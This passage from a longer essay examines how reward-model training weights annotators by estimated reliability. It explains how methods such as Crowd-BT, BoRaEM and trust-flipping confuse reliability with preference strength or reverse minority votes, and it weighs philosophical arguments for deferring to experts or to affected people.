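However, giving extra votes to the thirty users would make things worse, as it would for the patient who preferred the double dose. If a bleed is 10,000 times as bad as the sentence, each of the thirty has about 100 times as much at stake as each of the other users. Weighting their votes by 100 would then give 3,000 votes to the answer that endangers them. The developer should either work out the better answer from the consequences or tell the thirty about the danger and ask them again.

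Some developers already let a judgment about harm override a stated preference. For the safety data in Llama 2, annotators recorded whether each answer was safe as well as which one they preferred. Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, however strong the preference. Whitfill and Slocum also had an AI model rate the importance of the difference between two answers from 1 to 10. This is an easy way to find pairs where a lot may be at stake, but the ratings were based only on the text, so they couldn't reflect facts about a particular user, such as whether they took blood thinners.

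People's circumstances are a weaker guide to their stakes when the outcome is an experience that people value differently. Two patients with the same illness, income and job may disagree about whether less pain is worth feeling foggy all afternoon, and a developer who assigned both the same stakes would be guessing. If each patient understands the consequences and their answer hasn't changed a few weeks later, the strength of their preference is probably the best available evidence of their stakes.

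## Keeping reliability and preference strength apart in a reward model

An annotator who almost always picks the same kind of answer may be a careful judge, or she may just strongly prefer that kind of answer. Researchers can distinguish the two with test items and direct questions. But many training methods use neither, and instead estimate each annotator's reliability from her choices while fitting the reward scores. These methods can count a strong preference as accuracy, and can treat an annotator with opposing interests as if she were deliberately giving wrong answers.

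### One extra number per annotator

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added a reliability parameter to the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a probability η of agreeing with the true preference:

P(A preferred to B) = η × σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η) × σ(r_B − r_A)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). When η is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. As with log-odds weights, an annotator's labels have no effect when η is 0.5 and count for the other answer when η is below 0.5.

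Many later methods instead put the parameter inside the logistic function, like the β in the distortion example, but with a separate value for each annotator:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

The two forms describe different kinds of mistake.

| Score gap between the answers | Chance of picking the better one, Crowd-BT with η = 0.9 | Chance of picking the better one, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
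| 1 | 68% | 62% |
| 4 | 89% | 88% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |

Crowd-BT suits annotators who sometimes click the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, while the β form suits those who get easy comparisons right but struggle with close ones.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman's *The Expertise Problem* (2022) lets β depend on the pair as well as the annotator, because people are reliable about different things. They simulated four annotators, each with a different specialty, and trained software to balance a pole on a cart and to make a figure walk. When annotators were chosen at random, the average final reward was 396 for the cart and 259 for the walking figure. Assigning each pair to the annotator with the highest β for it raised these averages to 756 and 890, although the cart results varied widely between runs. The method used the true β values, which no developer has for real people. The "expertise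 problem" of the title is how to estimate them.

They define expertise as the ability to judge reliably according to one's own underlying preferences, but all four simulated annotators had the same preferences.

### How BoRaEM estimates reliability

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate β and the scores together without any test items. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, lets β run from −1 for an adversary, through 0 for someone who clicks at random, to 1 for an ideal annotator. It works as follows:

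1. Start with a guess at every score and every β.
2. For each comparison, multiply the annotator's β by the score gap to get x, and calculate κ = tanh(x/2)/(2x). This number replaces the awkward logistic formula with a quadratic one that is easy to maximise.
3. Update each annotator's β to Σd/(2Σκd²), where d is the score of the answer she chose minus the score of the one she rejected.
4. Hold every β fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the scores. Alternate between steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle, then go back to step 2.

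Suppose an annotator has compared four pairs, each with a current gap of 2, and picked the higher-scored answer three times. The values of d are 2, 2, 2 and −2. If β starts at 1, κ is 0.19 and the new β is 0.66. Another round with the same scores gives 0.57, and β settles at 0.55, where the formula gives her a 75% chance of picking the higher-scored answer. If she had picked the lower-scored answer three times out of four, β would have settled at −0.55.

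Doubling every score and halving every β would leave the predictions unchanged. BoRaEM therefore sets the average score to 0 and the typical size of a score to 1. That fixes the scale, but the algorithm still assumes that one set of scores is right for everybody and that each annotator's β stays the same from pair to pair.

Shejole and colleagues tested it on two sets of real comparisons. In one, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read.

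| Method | Faces, pairs ordered correctly | Passages, pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no reliability parameter | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

The gain on faces was tiny, perhaps because the data collectors had already removed annotators who failed on obvious pairs. BoRaEM's clearer advantage there was its speed. It took under 7 seconds, while Crowd-BT took 138.

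The researchers then added fake annotators to the face data. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As their share of the pool rose to 44%, BoRaEM and two closely related models held up best, while the plain Bradley–Terry model became much less accurate.

This is good evidence for questions that have a right answer. The people pictured had known ages, and the passages had standard reading levels. But the researchers also name social choice and the fine-tuning of language models as applications. People may want different things there, and the experiments don't cover that case.

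### Choices reveal only a product

Suppose Vera and Will each compare two answers, A and B, about a medicine. Vera has a β of 2 and a score gap of 1 in favor of A, while Will has a β of 1 and a gap of 2. β times the gap is 2 for both, so each chooses A 88% of the time.

If everyone shares the same scores, two annotators who compare the same pair must have the same gap. Any difference in how consistently they choose then has to come from β, and the model can call it reliability. If each person k has her own scores, the formula becomes

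P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_k(r_kA − r_kB))

and doubling β_k while halving all of that person's gaps changes nothing that the developer can observe. More comparisons measure the product more precisely, but they never split it.

Crowd-BT can partly separate reliability from preference strength, because random slips limit how often an annotator picks her favourite, whereas a weak preference does not. A developer could in principle detect this limit with many easy pairs. But an annotator who wants something unusual on one pair in ten would have much the same limit as one who misclicks on one in ten.

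Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this. Nobody can uniquely split a person's behaviour into what she wants and how well she pursues it, and preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They conclude that the split needs "normative" assumptions that observation alone can't supply. One such assumption is that everyone shares the same scores, which is reasonable for questions about doses but often false for questions of taste.

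Letting β vary by pair can easily make differences in taste look like difficulty in comparing options. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, re-examined an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. If everyone shares the same scores, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they would choose KitKat over fruit snacks 88% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time. A model in which β varies by pair could attribute this gap to people being bad at comparing KitKat with fruit snacks. But the data also fit a population in which everyone chooses with perfect consistency, and some people always want chocolate while others want fruit. Si found that differences in taste alone explained the pattern well, both in this experiment and in another on image similarity.

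Letting the reliability parameter β vary by pair, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman do, makes the ambiguity worse. Even if all annotators share the same scores, a pair on which each chooses A 88% of the time could have a large score gap and unreliable annotators, or a small gap and reliable ones.

### People who care more get more influence

Suppose Vera and Will are equally careful and like the same answers, but every difference matters twice as much to Vera. If two answers' scores differ by 1 for Will, they differ by 2 for Vera, so she picks the better answer 88% of the time and he picks it 73% of the time. A model that uses the same scores for both will give Vera twice Will's β.

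That affects the scores of every other pair they judge. When an annotator picks A, training pushes the gap r_A − r_B upwards by an amount proportional to

β × (1 − σ(β(r_A − r_B)))

If the two answers start with equal scores, a label pushes their scores apart with a force of β/2. With β at 2 for Vera and 1 for Will, that force is 1 for her label and 0.5 for his. If Vera picks A on a new pair and Will picks B, the best-fitting gap is 0.42 in favour of A, whereas equal weights would give a tie. If both answers were equally likely at the start, training with a weak penalty (τ = 0.1) turns that gap into odds of about 66 to 1 in favour of A.

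Vera's high β gives her label the most extra influence when she disagrees with the current scores. If A leads by 3 and both annotators pick B, her label shifts the scores toward B about twice as much as the other annotator's. When the scores already strongly favour the answer she picks, her label hardly changes them, despite her high β.

β is a badly flawed welfare weight, though some developers may accept it because people who care more arguably should have more say. It measures how consistently someone chooses, so the man on a blood thinner who can't tell which answer is safe gets a low β, although his life may depend on the choice. The same β also applies to questions of fact, so if Vera earned hers by caring about side effects, her opinion of a dose will count double too. And because the developer records the number as "reliability", nobody is likely to ask whether it reflects stakes.

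Methods for language models make similar assumptions. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) accept that open-ended tasks rarely have a single correct response. They still assume a hidden "true preference" for each pair, which they describe as a statistical device, and estimate annotators' reliability with a Dawid–Skene-style approach. Their method then gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. With the setting that controls this effect at 0.5, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.98 and a three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.53. This is sensible if the dissenters made a mistake. But if annotators split because their interests conflict, the pair gets less weight than one on which they all agree but none cares much, such as a pair that differs only by a spelling mistake.

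### When a vote counts for the other side

A negative β treats a person's votes as reversed, which can be useful. If someone asked to pick the older face misreads the instructions and always picks the younger one, their votes still show which face looks older. But a person who has the opposite preferences and expresses them accurately makes the same choices as a person who has the usual preferences and expresses them backwards. In the formula, β = −1 with the shared scores is identical to β = 1 with the scores reversed.

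Suppose ten people compare answers about when to take a daily tablet. Eight of them work days and two work nights. On many earlier pairs, the night workers rejected the answers the others liked, so the model's β is −1 for the night workers and 1 for the day workers. On a new pair, the day workers split 5 to 3 in favour of answer A, and both night workers pick B.

| Treatment of the two night workers | Votes for A | Votes for B | Fitted lead of A |
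|---|---|---|---|
| Counted like everyone else | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ignored | 5 | 3 | 0.51 |
| Reversed | 7 | 3 | 0.85 |

The night workers would have done better to stay at home.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, make reversal a central part of their method for training robots. Each annotator has a trust value that starts equal to everyone else's. During training, it rises if her choices agree with the current scores, shrinks towards zero if they seem unrelated, and turns negative if they are consistently opposed. A second weight depends on the size of the trust value, so while scores are equal, an annotator with half the trust of another has a quarter of the influence. If Will's trust is half of Vera's because he cares half as much, the method penalises him twice for caring less.

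A solution with every score and every trust value reversed fits the choices equally well, as a fully reversed solution does in truth inference. The method chooses between the two by starting all scores at zero, which gives everyone equal influence on the first step and lets the larger side set the direction. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable annotators and one who always opposed the true scores, the method found the right direction every time. With one reliable annotator and three opponents, it found the wrong direction every time and reversed the reliable one. In a larger set of simulations with ten annotators, it was right about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered opponents.

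So in practice, the method reverses the labels of annotators in the minority. This is correct for a question of fact only if the majority is right, and when annotators' interests conflict, it counts the minority's votes as support for the option they voted against.

In one task, where a simulated robot had to sweep an object into a hole and one annotator in four gave reversed answers, the method succeeded about 85% of the time, while the standard method it extends stayed near zero. But Hosseini and colleagues simulated every annotator and created the opponents by flipping the sign of the true reward, so none of them had interests of their own. They also proved that the scores and trust values can be recovered, apart from the overall scale and direction, if annotators' comparisons overlap enough. The proof, too, assumes shared scores, and the annotators in the robot experiments judged no pairs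 in common.

They report that an opponent can be more useful than someone who answers at random. With two reliable annotators, two random ones and one opponent, a simulated walker earned a reward of 533 after 500 comparisons. When a third random annotator replaced the opponent, it earned 263. This makes sense because consistent opposition contains information. But if a person's interests really are opposed, labeling more carefully lets the method use her labels against her more effectively.

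A vote can also count for the other side when the annotator's reliability is well above one half. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is correct by combining the annotator's reliability with the model's own prediction. Suppose an annotator has a reliability of 0.7 and picks B, but the model currently gives A a 90% chance of being the true preference. The estimated probability that her label is correct is

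(0.1 × 0.7)/(0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 21%

Training then counts her label as 0.21 of a vote for B and 0.79 for A. Cao and colleagues report that the method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, by up to 7.0 percentage points. It also did better on MultiPref, the dataset in which Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement to individual preferences. The method could have raised the average score there while overriding many of those preferences.

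### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to estimate β from test items alone and hold it fixed while fitting the scores, so that an annotator's tastes can't affect her estimated reliability. Everyone should answer the same items, or a random draw from one pool, so that nobody gets a higher β from easier questions. If one annotator gets 90% right and another 75%, their log-odds are 2.20 and 1.10, so the first gets twice the β of the second. This method assumes that test accuracy carries over to the real task, and it only makes sense for questions of fact.

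The answers to the test items also have to come from outside the annotation pool. Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer without an expert could use a pair as a test item if more than ten annotators have compared it and at least 90% agree. For questions of taste, that would treat the majority's preference as the correct answer.

Repeated comparisons help with a different problem, which is telling whether annotators are inconsistent or have lasting preferences that differ. If 60% of choices favour A, everyone may be choosing A 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always choose A while the rest always choose B. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. In both, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 48% of the time. But an annotator who sees the pair again disagrees with her own earlier choice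 48% of the time in the first case and never in the second. The rate of disagreement between annotators minus the rate at which they disagree with themselves is exactly half the variance of people's lasting preferences, on a scale where always choosing A is 1 and always choosing B is −1.

The proof assumes that annotators don't remember their earlier answers. The developer also has to keep a record of who gave each label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that most practical methods can't use anonymous data to recover how much preference gaps vary between people, though they can if each person's labels are linked.

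Repeating pairs can't distinguish a careless annotator from one with weak preferences. Vera and Will are equally careful, but Will's preferences are weaker, so he would contradict himself on 39% of repeated pairs and Vera on 21%. Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each annotator's contribution to training by a reliability score based on how consistent their answers are over time and across changes of wording and order. An annotator who consistently disagrees with the others would keep their full weight, but Will's contribution would still count for less because his preferences are weaker.

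A developer can separate reliability from preference strength by asking annotators how strong their preferences are and using their answers in the formula in place of the shared gap. If Vera reports a gap of 2 and Will a gap of 1, their choice rates of 88% and 73% both imply a reliability (β) of 1, and the spurious difference between them disappears. As with any strength scale, both annotators have to mean the same thing by "2".

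*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies how to put people's scores on a common scale when each person has rated only a few options. It proves that rescaling each person's scores separately can fail even when everyone agrees, because people have rated different options. Its method compares each pair of people using the options both have rated. This recovers the common scale if people's preferences differ only in scale, so it can't determine whether Vera really cares more than Will.

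Separate reward models avoid much of the problem. Coyne calls for separate pipelines, which suggests training one model to predict whether answers are correct, with a reliability parameter β for each annotator, and another to predict what people want, with no such parameter. This assumes the developer knows whether each label is a judgment of correctness or a preference.

Splitting a reward model into several parts does not by itself keep reliability and preference strength apart. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot's reward model with four components that can specialise in different criteria, and it had the best average results in all three sets of tasks tested. But the mix of components depends only on the robot's behaviour, not on who the annotator is, so the model makes the same prediction for two people who disagree about the same pair.

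Finally, the developer can cap influence. Allouah and colleagues designed a version of the median in which no voter can move any option's score by more than a chosen amount L. It picks the score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θ_n|

where θ_n is the score given by voter n. With L at 0.1, one voter who gives an option 1,000 points only raises its score from 0 to 0.1. If 12 voters each give it 2 points, its score is 1.2, and it takes 20 of them to reach 2. Ordinary means and medians have no such limit, since a lone voter determines both.

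The main attraction of a cap is that it works whatever the reason for someone's large influence, but this means it also holds back real experts along with people who merely feel strongly. This version also keeps an option's score close to zero when only a few people have rated it, which may hurt small groups. In a reward model, a simpler safeguard is to keep β between, say, 0.5 and 2 for questions of fact and set it to 1 for questions of preference, so that nobody's vote can be reversed. The optional cap in Hosseini and colleagues' method limits how much trust can change at each step, so it can slow a reversal but not prevent it.

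### Auditing who gains and loses weight

A developer can't detect these problems by checking how well the model predicts annotators' choices. Giving the night workers a negative β improves the predictions, because they really do tend to choose the opposite of what the others like. The developer needs to look at the weights themselves:

1. Fit the reward model once with every β set to 1 and once with the estimated values.
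2. For each group of annotators, compare its share of the labels with its share of the total weight, ignoring signs, and count the negative values.
3. Put these figures beside the group's accuracy on test items and its stated preference strength.
4. List the pairs on which the two models favour different answers, and read them.

Here is an invented audit of 100 annotators who each labelled the same number of answers about a medicine. Test accuracy refers to doses.

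| Group | Share of labels | Average β | Share of weight | Test accuracy | Stated strength (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pharmacists | 10% | 1.0 | 11% | 95% | 5 |
| 60 patients who work days | 60% | 1.2 | 77% | 70% | 8 |
| 20 patients who work nights | 20% | −0.4 | 9%, reversed | 70% | 8 |
| 10 people who don't take the medicine | 10% | 0.3 | 3% | 70% | 2 |

The pharmacists' share hardly changed, though they would have gained the most if β measured accuracy. The day workers gained 17 percentage points with the same test accuracy as the other lay groups. The weight given to people who don't take the medicine fell by more than two-thirds, probably because they care little which answer they get. The night workers match the day workers in both accuracy and stated preference strength, so neither factor can explain why the model reversed the night workers' votes.

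The developer then looks at two pairs. The first is about which dose is right, and A is correct. Nine of the ten pharmacists pick A, but 60% of each of the other groups picks B. The second is about whether to take the tablet in the morning or the evening. Day workers prefer the morning by 33 to 27, night workers prefer the evening by 18 to 2, and the other two groups split evenly.

| Weights | Dose, A to B | Timing, morning to evening |
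|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 45 to 55 | 45 to 55 |
| Estimated β | 43.8 to 49.2 | 53.3 to 39.7 |
| Suited to the question | 57.0 to 48.7 | 35 to 45 |

The last row weights votes on the dose by log-odds computed from the test items, assuming independent errors, and gives each patient one vote on the timing. Weighting by the estimated β values gives the wrong result on both pairs. It still ranks the wrong dose first, because the pharmacists get no more weight than people who feel strongly, and it overturns the patients' choice of the evening.

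Before changing anything, the developer should ask a few of the night workers why they chose as they did. If they say they misread the question, their labels need correcting. If they say they sleep until three in the afternoon, the model has wrongly scored them as unreliable because of their working hours.

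## Choosing between deference to experts and deference to affected people

Sometimes pharmacists and patients still want different answers after the developer has asked clearer questions and corrected the weights. She then has to defer to somebody, letting that person's judgment replace her own. Experts have a claim to deference because they are more often right. The people who will live with the result have a claim because they have the most to lose and because some of the decisions are theirs to make. They may also know things the experts don't, but that is a claim to expertise, and the developer can test it as she would test the experts' claim.

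### The argument for experts

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out an old argument for giving power to the knowledgeable: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and whoever knows them should rule, so the elite should rule. A similar argument about annotators would go like this:

1. The question has a right answer.
2. Some annotators are more likely than others to find it.
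3. The developer can tell who they are.
4. The model will be right more often if their judgments replace everyone else's than if the developer mixes them together.
5. The developer should therefore train the model on their judgments alone.

Questions about doses have right answers, pharmacists find them more often than patients do, and test items can show which pharmacists are good at it. But it is doubtful that pharmacists' judgments should replace patients' judgments, because adding weaker judges can improve accuracy, as it did when three people with competence 0.6 joined two with competence 0.9.

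The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known defence of replacement. Under his "normal justification thesis", explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), someone has authority over you if you would better follow the reasons that already apply to you by obeying their directives than by deciding for yourself. Their directive then replaces your own reasons. Authority therefore depends on the people involved and the subject. A pharmacist may have authority over a patient about doses, but not over a better pharmacist, and not over anyone about money.

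Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) reports her view that I should treat someone as an authority when I conscientiously judge that believing what that person believes is more likely to give me the truth than working it out myself. The authority's belief then "replaces my other reasons" rather than being added to them, which philosophers call preemption.

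The main argument for preemption is about track records. Raz imagines someone who makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's view some extra weight. She will still overrule the authority in some cases, and in those cases she makes mistakes at her own, higher rate. Suppose a pharmacist is right about 90% of doses and a patient about 60%, with independent errors. They disagree about 42% of doses. If the patient sides with herself in a random half of those cases, she is right 75% of the time, compared with 90% if she always follows the pharmacist.

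Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. People who try to predict the color tend to guess green 75% of the time, which makes them right in only 62.5% of cases. Rats always choose green and are right in 75% of cases.

### Expert opinion as evidence

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that experts are advisers. Their opinions are evidence, often very strong, to be weighed with all the other evidence. In court, for example, jurors hear experts from both sides and still have to reach their own verdict.

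Her best point against the track-record argument is that it supports following the expert, not discarding everything else. A person could keep all their own reasons and find that the expert's opinion always outweighs them. The log-odds rule works like this. A pharmacist with competence 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and a patient with 0.6 has 0.41, so the pharmacist wins every disagreement between the two. But if six patients independently contradict the pharmacist, their combined weight is 2.43 and they win. Someone following preemption would ignore all six. Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, whereas weights can settle the disagreement or show a tie.

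Lackey also proposes deferring to the expert except when you know she is wrong, which would work better than always deferring. Suppose a pharmacist gets 95 doses out of 100 right, and in two of the other five cases the patient knows that the pharmacist has misread her weight. If the patient objects only in those two cases, 97 doses are right. The danger is that people feel certain too often. If the patient also overrules the pharmacist in eight cases where the pharmacist was right, only 89 doses are right.

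Zagzebski does allow you to reject outrageous advice. If a doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you would trust the doctor less than your own belief that this is too many. Lackey answers that comparing your trust in each is just weighing evidence, which preemption was supposed to rule out.

Jäger discusses an attempt by Constantin and Grundmann to save preemption. In one example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann say the layperson may trust her eyes, because a question she can check this well no longer belongs to the astronomer's field. Jäger points out the odd consequence that the astronomer would also lose her authority if the layperson looked up and saw the comet.

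Lackey seems right about what expert opinion is, but preemption makes more sense as a policy for people who can't trust their own weighing. Her example, which she gives as support for the other side, is someone who is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If he weighs the colleague's view against his own impressions, the prejudice that spoiled them may also spoil the weighing. A developer is in a similar position when she likes one of the answers. She would be sensible to fix the weights before she sees the labels, and to overrule the experts only where she can write down a specific fact they missed.

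Treating experts as advisers also means collecting their reasons along with their labels. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague said so. She hasn't seen the test results and couldn't answer questions about them. The diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks the oncologist is in no position to assert it as an expert. A developer who receives a label without a reason is in much the same position as the patient. If the pharmacist adds "too high for this kidney function", someone else can check it.

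### Telling who the experts are

Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence: how well each argues against the other, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials they have, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are the right criteria but doubts that novices can use them where they most need to. A well-prepared industry lobbyist may outshine a real climate scientist in debate. Counting the experts on each side helps only if they reached their views independently enough, but scientists routinely and legitimately rely on one another, and it takes expertise to know how much reliance is too much in a given field. In Levy's view, novices mostly use the criteria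 to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which doesn't help anyone who started with unreliable sources.

*Authority and Expertise* argues that a related difficulty can defeat the political case for obeying experts. An expert's guidance is valuable because it saves people from having to assess the reasons themselves, and it loses that value if identifying what the expert requires is just as hard.

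A developer who can write test items avoids most of this problem because she can measure track records directly. She can count how many planted errors each pharmacist finds without understanding pharmacology, but she needs an answer key she can trust. Levy's pessimism still fully applies to questions for which nobody can write such a key.

### Moral expertise

Whether a chatbot should help someone write an anonymous letter exposing an affair is partly a moral question, so a developer might want to give more weight to annotators trained in ethics. But the developer may not be able to tell which of them have better moral judgment. Sarah McGrath, quoted by Lackey, argues that we identify experts most easily when we can independently check who gets things right, and that any such check for morality is itself controversial. Without one, the developer can't estimate p, the probability that an annotator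 is right, which the log-odds rule requires.

Some philosophers object to moral deference even where moral experts exist. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills describes the common view that it is important to make up your own mind on distinctively moral questions. Relying solely on someone's word that eating animals is wrong seems odd in a way that relying on a weather forecast does not.

The objection is weaker than it looks because, as McGrath (2023) argues, it can be reasonable to adopt another person's moral view even when that person has no extra factual information, and even if ethics could never be a theoretical science. A man who is bad at recognising sexism has good reason to listen to a colleague who is good at it. But his reason depends on already knowing that he is bad at it and she is good at it, and a developer usually can't establish this about a hundred strangers.

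Goldman distinguishes a field's main questions from secondary questions about its evidence and arguments. Ethicists disagree about whether abortion is wrong, but they largely agree about which considerations matter. A developer can therefore test an annotator's knowledge of those considerations without deciding the moral question. That would justify asking ethicists to list what an answer has left out, but not tripling the weight of their votes on what the model should say. Their role would be similar to that of a hospital ethics consultant, who helps a family think through a decision.

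### Mill's extra votes

David Estlund argues that even if experts knew best and everyone could tell who they were, they still wouldn't have a right to rule. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Someone who is right about what the law should be needs a further reason why others must obey her. Estlund thinks expertise can supply that reason only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken.

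John Stuart Mill's voting scheme is a good test of the choice between deferring to experts and deferring to affected people. In 1859 he suggested that if an unskilled labourer had one vote, a skilled one should have two, a foreman three, and a lawyer or doctor five or six. He later added that people without a profession should be able to earn extra votes by examination, and that the educated alone must never have enough votes to overrule everyone else.

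Mill's numbers could be reasonable as epistemic weights. If a labourer has competence 0.55 on some question of fact, his log-odds weight is 0.20. Six times that is 1.20, which would be correct for a doctor with competence 0.77. But Mill hadn't measured competence. He used occupation as a stand-in for it, and he applied the same weights to every question, including ones on which the labourer's and the doctor's interests conflict.

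Estlund mainly worries that educated people may share a bias that outweighs what they have learned. He was answering the economist Bryan Caplan, and accepts that Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion, but people haven't always known to check for those, and there may be other sources of bias. A shared bias means that people's errors aren't independent, so the arithmetic of blocs applies. In the extreme case, 100 doctors who all make the same mistakes should get a combined weight of 1.20, and seven labourers with independent errors should outweigh them. Mill's scheme would give the doctors 600 votes and the labourers seven.

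Caplan replied that majorities boss people around too. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he wrote that "because I know best" sounds like a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test of acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that bosses can be legitimate and insisted only that knowing best doesn't make them so. Caplan's first point is a fair warning to developers that letting most annotators decide also needs a reason.

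In a reply that Caplan discusses in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Jason Brennan argues that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others, without claiming that competence entitles anyone to power. The equivalent for annotators is a minimum test score, with equal weights for everyone who passes. That is reasonable for questions about doses, but for questions about what people want, it would exclude the interests of everyone who failed.

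Estlund's objection is about authority, and weighting a pharmacist's label doesn't give her authority over patients, who can still refuse the tablet. Her claim to know more about doses would also pass his test, since few reasonable people deny it and test results can support it. A claim that graduates know better whether a chatbot should discuss abortion would fail it. The objection matters more where people can't walk away, for example if a benefits office answers claimants only through a chatbot.

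### The argument for affected people

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin defended it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He thinks countries are roughly right to give votes to their residents, and that the best explanation is that neighbours' interests usually depend on one another. This explanation doesn't support excluding people in other countries when a decision seriously affects them.

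Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from a similar ideal for AI, that feedback should come from everyone a system will affect. Since it is impossible to ask everyone, they suggest choosing a representative sample, letting people elect representatives, or letting people delegate their say to someone they trust. Developers have mostly recruited annotators through online work platforms, which does not ensure that the annotators resemble the people affected.

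Autonomy is a separate argument. Raz limited his own theory with an "independence condition", which recognizes that sometimes it matters more that a person decides for herself than that she decides well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, government psychologists could direct a man called Alf to better friends than he would choose, but it would still be better for him to choose his own. Stephen Darwall makes a related point about a financial adviser, who has no standing to demand that her client always obey her, even though he would be richer if he did.

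These examples concern decisions about a person's own life, where autonomy is a reason for the chatbot to leave the decision to the person it is talking to. Autonomy gives little support for extra votes for annotators who resemble that person, because if a majority of patients votes for the model to recommend an operation, a patient in the minority has no more control over her treatment than if surgeons had decided.

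### What affected people know

Feminist thinkers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed standpoint theory in the 1970s and 1980s. It holds that people in a subordinate position often notice features of a social arrangement that those above them miss, because they have to understand both sides of it to get by. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave the example of Black women who worked as servants in white households and saw the families' lives up close without belonging to them. Harding stressed that this insight isn't automatic and that people achieve it by thinking critically about their situation.

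This is an argument for epistemic weight, although it often appears alongside arguments about justice. If it is true of some question, affected people should predict the answers better than others do. A developer could test this in four steps:

1. Collect outputs that may harm a particular group.
2. Ask annotators inside and outside the group to predict which outputs will cause harm, and of what kind.
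3. Find out what happened, by asking a fresh sample of the group or by observing what people did after reading each output.
4. Weight each annotator by her own score.

Suppose annotators from the affected group are right 80% of the time and others 65%, which gives them log-odds weights of 1.39 and 0.62. An outsider who scores 80% because she has worked with the group for years should also get 1.39, and a member who scores 65% should get 0.62. That fits Harding's view that membership alone isn't enough. If the two groups score the same, members get no extra epistemic weight on that task, but their stakes don't change.

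How the developer should use the fresh sample in the third step depends on the question. Group members' reactions are the correct standard for whether an output offends the group, but their opinions are only evidence about whether it makes women less likely to see a doctor. For that, the developer needs to know how many women went.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders miss things. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on widely used labels were up to twice as likely to mark tweets as offensive when African Americans wrote them. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect. So some of the original labels reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect, and giving outsiders information about it was part of the remedy.

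### Who counts, and who is missing

Goodin saw a serious circularity in his own principle, because who is affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. To avoid this, he would give a vote to everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which on most questions means nearly everybody in the world. He therefore also considered second-best remedies, such as limiting what a group may decide or making it compensate outsiders.

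Giving people power in proportion to their stakes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Leaving out one person with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 units hardly matters, because her expected loss is 0.001 units, but leaving out a million people like her ignores an expected loss of 1,000 units. When a chatbot advises people about sedatives, other drivers on the road each face a small risk of this kind. No sample of users will include them in their role as other drivers, so the developer has to estimate their losses and add them to the total.

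Small children and animals have interests but can't label anything, so Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated people represent them. A representative's vote for a child should be weighted by how much the child has at stake and by how well the representative judges what is good for the child, since that competence determines how much anyone can learn from the vote. With a stake s of 10 and a competence p of 0.8, the formula s(2p − 1) gives a weight of 6. The representative's own preferences should not count in that vote.

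A developer can also protect people without giving them votes. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to choose a model that makes

Σ w_n U_n

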